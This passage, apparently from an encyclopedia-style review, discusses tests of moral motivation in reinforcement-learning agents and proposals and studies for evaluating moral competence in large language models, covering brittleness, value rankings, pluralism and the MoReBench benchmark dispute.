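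The researchers did not run the comparison with a morally neutral behaviour, so they write that they "cannot conclude anything yet" about these agents' moral cognition. The apparent commitment to helping could be general inflexibility. The researchers also doubt that the agents would pass such a test. Removing the short agent would leave the tall agent's actions with no moral significance, but they think the tall agents would be unlikely to detect the difference and behave differently. Agent A might still cross the desert to drop fruit.

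A fair neutral task would be easy enough to build. The tall agent could cross the same desert for a richer fruit of its own, and the researchers could check whether it gives up sooner than when it is helping.

### What else could produce the pattern

The agents may also have differed in how well they learned. The reward formula applies the penalty for being ahead at every step. If the tall agent stays ahead and future reward isn't discounted, one fruit for the short agent reduces the tall agent's total penalty by β · (1 + 0.975 + 0.975² + …), or 40β. For Agent C that is 10, equal to the reward from ten fruits before any penalty. Discounting would shrink this figure, but an agent that maximised its reward well should still have crossed some desert to help.

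Agent C may have failed to learn that the trip was worthwhile. This is harder to learn when the desert is wide, because the benefit comes long after the first step, and a small β makes the benefit even weaker. In that case, Agent A would have persisted partly because the trip's value was easier for it to learn. The short agents may also have contributed, since a helping event requires a partner that signals what it needs, and a partner that often gets help has more reason to learn to signal.

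The desert is also an imperfect measure of cost. The tall agent can live on yellow fruit, so the rules described don't seem to stop it from crossing once and settling at the yellow end. A wider desert would then make that one crossing harder, but each act of help afterward would take little effort.

### From persistence to a moral motive

The researchers put the concern for others into the reward themselves. This is open to an obvious objection, but it helps in checking the measure, because they knew how much weight each agent's reward gave to its partner. The amount of helping followed the same order as those weights. However, there was only one tall agent at each of the three settings, so the agents would fall into that order one time in six even if β made no difference. The check needs repeating with more agents.

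A built-in concern may still be a moral one. Mao and colleagues designed the test to apply to both learned and innate dispositions, partly to avoid the dispute over how much of human morality is innate. Anyone who disqualifies Agent A because engineers chose its reward has to explain why evolution's influence on human sympathy does not disqualify people too.

The formula the engineers built in is a bigger problem. It penalises an agent for being better off than its partner, and the agent can avoid that penalty by eating less as well as by helping. Once the short agent has caught up, the tall agent gains nothing by feeding it further. The penalty is closer to discomfort at having an advantage than to concern for someone's welfare, and counting helping events cannot distinguish the two.

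The same difficulty arises with people, because cost insensitivity measures how strong a motive is, not what it is for. A volunteer who is badly in love might work double shifts beside his date without complaint, but refuse to walk an extra street for a better coffee. He would meet both criteria, though his motive would still be the date. Only removing the date would reveal this. The volunteer example includes that step, but the experiment with the agents varied only the cost. An equivalent step would be to feed the short agent some other way and see whether the tall agent keeps delivering fruit.

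Animal researchers often devalue a reward to separate purposeful actions from habits. A purposeful action stops when its reward loses its value, so a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants is acting from habit. Yet the volunteer who keeps working after his date has gone gets moral credit. These two interpretations are consistent only if the date was never the volunteer's real goal. To rule out habit, one would also have to take away the point of helping, for instance by telling him that the charity has all the staff it needs. If he cares about the charity's work, he should then stop.

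More persistence is also not always morally better. Mao and colleagues accept that even a sincerely motivated volunteer will cut back if the shifts become long enough, but their criteria set no point beyond which persistence stops counting in an agent's favour. A father who stays at the food bank while his sick child waits at home is less sensitive to cost than one who leaves, but most people would not think him the better man. The test works best when the cost falls only on the helper, as in the desert example.

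Haas's account of the mind would explain why a test of this kind measures the strength of a motive more easily than its content. If people use the same valuation process for moral and non-moral choices, no special mechanism distinguishes moral motives. They must differ in what the agent values, and researchers can identify that only by varying the things the agent might value one at a time. The test does not depend on her account and would apply equally if the mind had a separate moral faculty.

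### Other approaches since 2023

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), a later paper on related questions, proposes building the reasons into a reinforcement learning agent instead of inferring them from its behaviour.

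## Moral competence in large language models

A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce language, can recommend generosity without giving anything up. A test based on what an agent gives up therefore doesn't work for LLMs, and researchers need other evidence of what their moral answers depend on. Haas first wrote about LLMs as a source of harm. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), written with Laura Weidinger and many others, covers six areas of risk: discrimination and toxic language, information hazards such as leaks of private data, misinformation, malicious use, the dangers of conversing with a humanlike system, and wider economic and environmental harm. A 2022 conference version identifies 21 risks within these areas.

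In her later work, Haas considers what evidence would show that a language model has moral competence and doesn't just give good answers. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in February, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) define moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The eleven authors include May, her opponent in the earlier dispute over whether moral judgement is reasoning.

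The difference matters, they argue, for predicting what a model will do, establishing how far the public should trust it, and justifying any claim that it has moral abilities. Suppose two models give the same good advice on a hundred familiar dilemmas, one by weighing the interests at stake and the other by reproducing what people usually write. Only the first gives much reason to expect good advice on an unfamiliar dilemma. A hospital that wanted a model to help allocate transplant organs would need to know which kind it had.

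The public may already trust the moral reasoning of language models more than the evidence supports. May told UAB Reporter (2026), a news outlet of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times*'s Ethicist column. Some researchers have concluded that the models have moral expertise, but May objects that this "presumes a capacity that we don't have tests for".

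### Imitation and unfamiliar cases

The first obstacle, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. As *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains, nothing in an LLM's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in the answer. Standard dilemmas do little to distinguish imitation from understanding, because the training text contains both the dilemmas and decades of commentary on them.

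The proposed remedy is to write new, adversarial cases in which the familiar response is wrong. In one example, according to UAB Reporter, a father is also his child's half-brother as a result of artificial insemination. This can happen if a man donates sperm so that his infertile son and daughter-in-law can have a child. A model that matched this story to the nearest familiar one would condemn it as incest, but no relatives have sex, and the child's biological parents are unrelated to each other. A model could still object to the arrangement, perhaps because it might confuse or burden the child, so an evaluator has to examine the model's reason as well as its verdict.

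Evaluators will also need a steady supply of new cases like these, because later models may train on published ones along with the explanation of the trick.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 LLMs, gives some support to the worry about imitation. It classified the models' justifications on a scale of moral development that runs from obedience and self-interest up to universal principles. Nearly all used the language of the top two stages, regardless of the dilemma, model size or prompt, which is not how most people reason. Uniform language alone is weak evidence, since a model could respond to the details of a case and still describe them in an elevated style. Stronger evidence is that some of the models gave justifications that did not fit the actions they chose. The study recommends pairs of dilemmas in which the impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the correct action,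 which is close to what Haas and her co-authors have in mind.

### Which details change the answer

Moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, and context determines which of them count. Haas and her co-authors call this moral multidimensionality. Lying to one's spouse, for example, is usually wrong, but it is usually acceptable if the lie protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. The proposed test therefore varies the details of one scenario and checks which changes affect a model's answer.

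Evaluators have to check for two ways a model can fail this test. A model that changes its verdict from Monday to Tuesday is responding to something irrelevant. A model that condemns every lie correctly ignores the day of the week, but it also ignores relevant facts, such as that a lie was told to keep a surprise party secret.

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested whether irrelevant material influences language models. They assembled 1,000 short cases about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, in settings that ranged from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. They added distractions to each case, such as an unrelated emotional anecdote, superfluous details or part of someone else's chat. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features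 of every case with and without the distractions.

The researchers compared the lists using software that converts text into vectors, which point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. A score of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Each model's lists for the same case, with and without distractions, had an average similarity between 0.80 and 0.86, while its lists for unrelated cases scored only 0.57 to 0.69. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the features were about. A much smaller model scored far lower, sometimes no higher than the level for unrelated cases, so the measure can detect at least large failures.

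An average similarity score could easily miss a small but decisive omission. Suppose a model lists five features of a medical case, including the fact that the patient never consented, and a distraction makes it omit that one. If the other four each have a match scoring 0.95 and the missing feature's nearest match scores 0.6, the average is 0.88, which is higher than any of the eight models' averages, even though the model omitted the most important fact. Kilov and colleagues say that stability is necessary but not sufficient, because a model that returned the same generic list for every case would look perfectly stable.

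Their conclusion is still more favourable to the models than those of many earlier studies. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, found that irrelevant material could affect models' moral judgements. Shaw and colleagues, whose emotional anecdotes the 2026 study borrowed, found that such material could shift judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases (reported in Zhu and Lazar 2026, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*). The studies used different models and measured different things, so their findings need not conflict. But if an anecdote can change a model's verdict without changing the considerations it lists, the verdict depends on more than that list. A test of moral competence would have to measure both the list and the verdict in the same model.

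### Wording, format and order

A model's answer can also change when the scenario stays the same. Haas and colleagues call this brittleness, and they cite research in which models gave "directly opposite answers to identical questions" when the format changed from multiple choice to a brief open-ended reply. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected the responses. They conclude that earlier claims about the moral preferences of LLMs do not hold up. In their roadmap, Haas and colleagues propose repeating each scenario in several wordings and formats.

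In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern that any consistent weighing of values should produce. If a model judges A worse than B, and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C. Otherwise no ranking of the three can explain its answers. The researchers showed five models pairs of one-sentence wrongs and asked which was worse. The wrongs violated seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers presented all 21 pairings of these principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, giving 12 sets of answers per model and 60 in all.

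They read the probability that the model assigned to each of the two possible replies, instead of asking each question many times. P(x, y) is the probability that the model picks x as worse than y. A ranking fits the answers weakly if P(x, y) is at least 0.5 whenever x ranks as worse than y, and decisively if it is at least 0.9 in every such case. Of the 60 sets, 36 had a ranking that fitted at least weakly, but only 8 had one that fitted decisively. Six of those 8 came from GPT-5.2.

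The 60% result is far above chance, though Wasson and colleagues treat it as poor. There are 2,097,152 ways to choose a winner in each of 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them match a ranking of seven items, so coin-flipping would produce a ranking about once in 416 attempts. The models' answers clearly have structure, but that structure need not be moral. If the pairs follow a fixed list of principles, a model that always picks the first situation will produce a perfect ranking, and swapping the order within every pair will reverse that ranking.

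Something like this seems to have happened in some cases. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm ranked as the worst wrong with the sentences in one order and as the second least bad with the order reversed. Across the five models, reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, since even a swap between two neighbouring principles counts as a change. Still, the order of the sentences is morally irrelevant, so the result supports the roadmap's case for repeated testing.

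The researchers also averaged each model's 12 answers to every pair. Four of the five models then appeared to share nearly the same stable ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, much as most people rank them. Yet for three of the four, the average ranking matched none of the rankings the model had produced. Averaging may cancel a bias towards the first option and reveal a weak but real preference, but a user asks a question once and in one order, so the answer they get doesn't benefit from averaging.

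Wasson and colleagues ran all five models with reasoning switched off, because their method requires a reply produced before any deliberation. Kilov and colleagues used newer models at a high reasoning setting. These differences could explain part of the contrast between the two studies. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether deliberation would make the rankings more consistent.

### One standard or several

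Even a model that ignored every irrelevant detail would face disagreement about the relevant ones. Reasonable moral standards vary across cultures and domains, which Haas and her co-authors call the problem of moral pluralism. They suggest that developing culturally specific evaluations may take a global initiative. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) argue that if reasonable people disagree, evaluators cannot score every verdict against a single correct answer and should assess the reasoning instead.

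Culturally specific evaluations would still need limits on which responses count as acceptable. In *Moral evaluations*, a set of class notes from Stanford, one student asks how to define a "culturally acceptable range of responses" and what to do when people disagree about it. As with the ultimatum game, testers could know each group's norm and still not know which one applies between groups. They would also have to decide whether a group's dissenters should have a say in what counts as acceptable.

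Variation in a model's answers is not always a sign of pluralism. According to Wasson and colleagues, the roadmap favours models that can accommodate several sets of moral commitments for different users. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, see the same flexibility as a difficulty, since a model that can answer from incompatible perspectives may have no stable standpoint of its own. Both could be right, depending on why the answers vary. A model is adapting to something relevant if it changes its advice on funeral customs when it learns where the family lives, but not if it changes the advice because the options are listed in a different order.

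Wasson and colleagues tried to measure pluralism by asking whether a model's answers could come from a mixture of rankings, with one ranking drawn at random for each answer. Any such mixture has to satisfy, among other conditions,

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

For example, a model that always judges x worse than y and y worse than z, but judges x worse than z only half the time, scores 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and fails. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed the full test. However, this is a doubtful measure of what Haas and her co-authors want. A pluralist adviser would choose a standard to suit the user rather than draw one at random, and the prompts contained no information about the user or the culture. A better experiment would add that information and check whether the rankings change appropriately.

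### Evidence that models reason well

The most detailed case for the models comes from a dispute over a benchmark. In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), including the roadmap's co-author Sydney Levine, collected 1,000 moral dilemmas with scoring criteria written by experts. An AI judge decides which criteria a model's answer meets. Even strong models met only about 60–75% of the criteria, weighted by importance.

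Zhu and Lazar argue that the low scores reflect the test more than the models. Because nobody had asked the models to mention every consideration, Zhu and Lazar gave them the experts' task of writing scoring criteria. They then measured what share of the human criteria appeared in each model's list on a sample of 100 dilemmas.

| Model | Human criteria covered by the model's list (%) | Score for its open-ended answer (%) |
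|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The models' lists also contained many points that the experts had missed. In 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the human side, 11 models contributed 5,748 points of their own, against 2,542 that appeared only in the human lists. Nearly two-thirds of the difference came from points about practical wisdom and framing, such as presenting both sides or suggesting workable steps. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of these may not count as moral considerations. The models and the experts were about equal on consequences, harms and benefits.

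They then found that 44% of the human criteria broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. Some combined several requirements, such as that a solution be both suitable and humane. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

This is good evidence that the original benchmark underestimated the models, but it is less clear how good they are. After the rewriting, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, almost as high as Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2. Either small models analyse moral problems nearly as well as the largest ones, or the easier criteria no longer measure the difference.

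The table also shows that the small models could list most of the relevant considerations but used far fewer of them in their open-ended answers. This is a further limit, because moral competence concerns the considerations an answer is based on. A model could also produce such a list from memory, which is the facsimile problem again. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results do not settle whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons. Their findings therefore challenge pessimism about moral performance but leave the roadmap's distinction between performance and competence intact.

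### What tests of output can establish

Some critics doubt that any test of this kind could reveal moral competence. Freire and colleagues observe that accounts of human moral judgement usually include emotion, embodied experience and participation in a community's practices. They argue that if competence also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current LLMs do not have it. On that view, a model could pass every test in the roadmap without being morally competent.

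The roadmap's definition avoids this objection because it requires only that a model's outputs be appropriate and rest on relevant considerations, not that the model care about those considerations. Freire and colleagues themselves distinguish competence from moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility. But the narrower definition also limits what a successful test would justify. Success could justify relying on a model's advice about a transplant list, but not blaming the model for bad advice or crediting it with compassion.

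The phrase "on the basis of" raises a related difficulty. Varying the details of a case shows which of them an answer depends on, but many internal processes could produce the same dependence. People accept such evidence when judging one another, but researchers can also look inside a model, and *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* recommends studying internal representations alongside outputs.

Another objection is that people might fail the same tests. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that human moral judgements also shift with the order and wording of scenarios. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against "anthropocentric bias", which includes holding models to standards that humans would not meet. It also points out that failing a test does not prove that a capacity is absent. A child may fail a test about other people's false beliefs because she misunderstands the question, and a model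 may likewise fail because of the format. Brittleness could then reflect a fault in how a model expresses its competence rather than a lack of competence.

One reply is that a person who favours the first option misjudges a few cases, while a widely used model can repeat the same bias for millions of users. The bias therefore matters when deciding whether to deploy the model, even if people share it. Comparison with people matters more when judging whether the model is morally competent, and Zhu and Lazar note that this comparison is often missing. Without human answers to the MoReBench dilemmas, nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is better or worse than a person's.

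The roadmap is also a research programme, not a finished test. It calls for adversarial and confirmatory evaluations but, according to its critics and supporters, supplies no agreed scoring system. Other researchers have begun to address this. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring competence by structural conditions, without a human baseline, whereas the 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues compares models with ethicists. MINT Lab's overview of the field, *Language Model Moral Competence*, finds that benchmarks define moral competence differently, which leads to different conclusions about the models.

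May personally does not believe that current AI systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. It will be hard to say what result should change his mind until researchers agree on how much sensitivity to relevant details moral competence requires and how much brittleness it allows.
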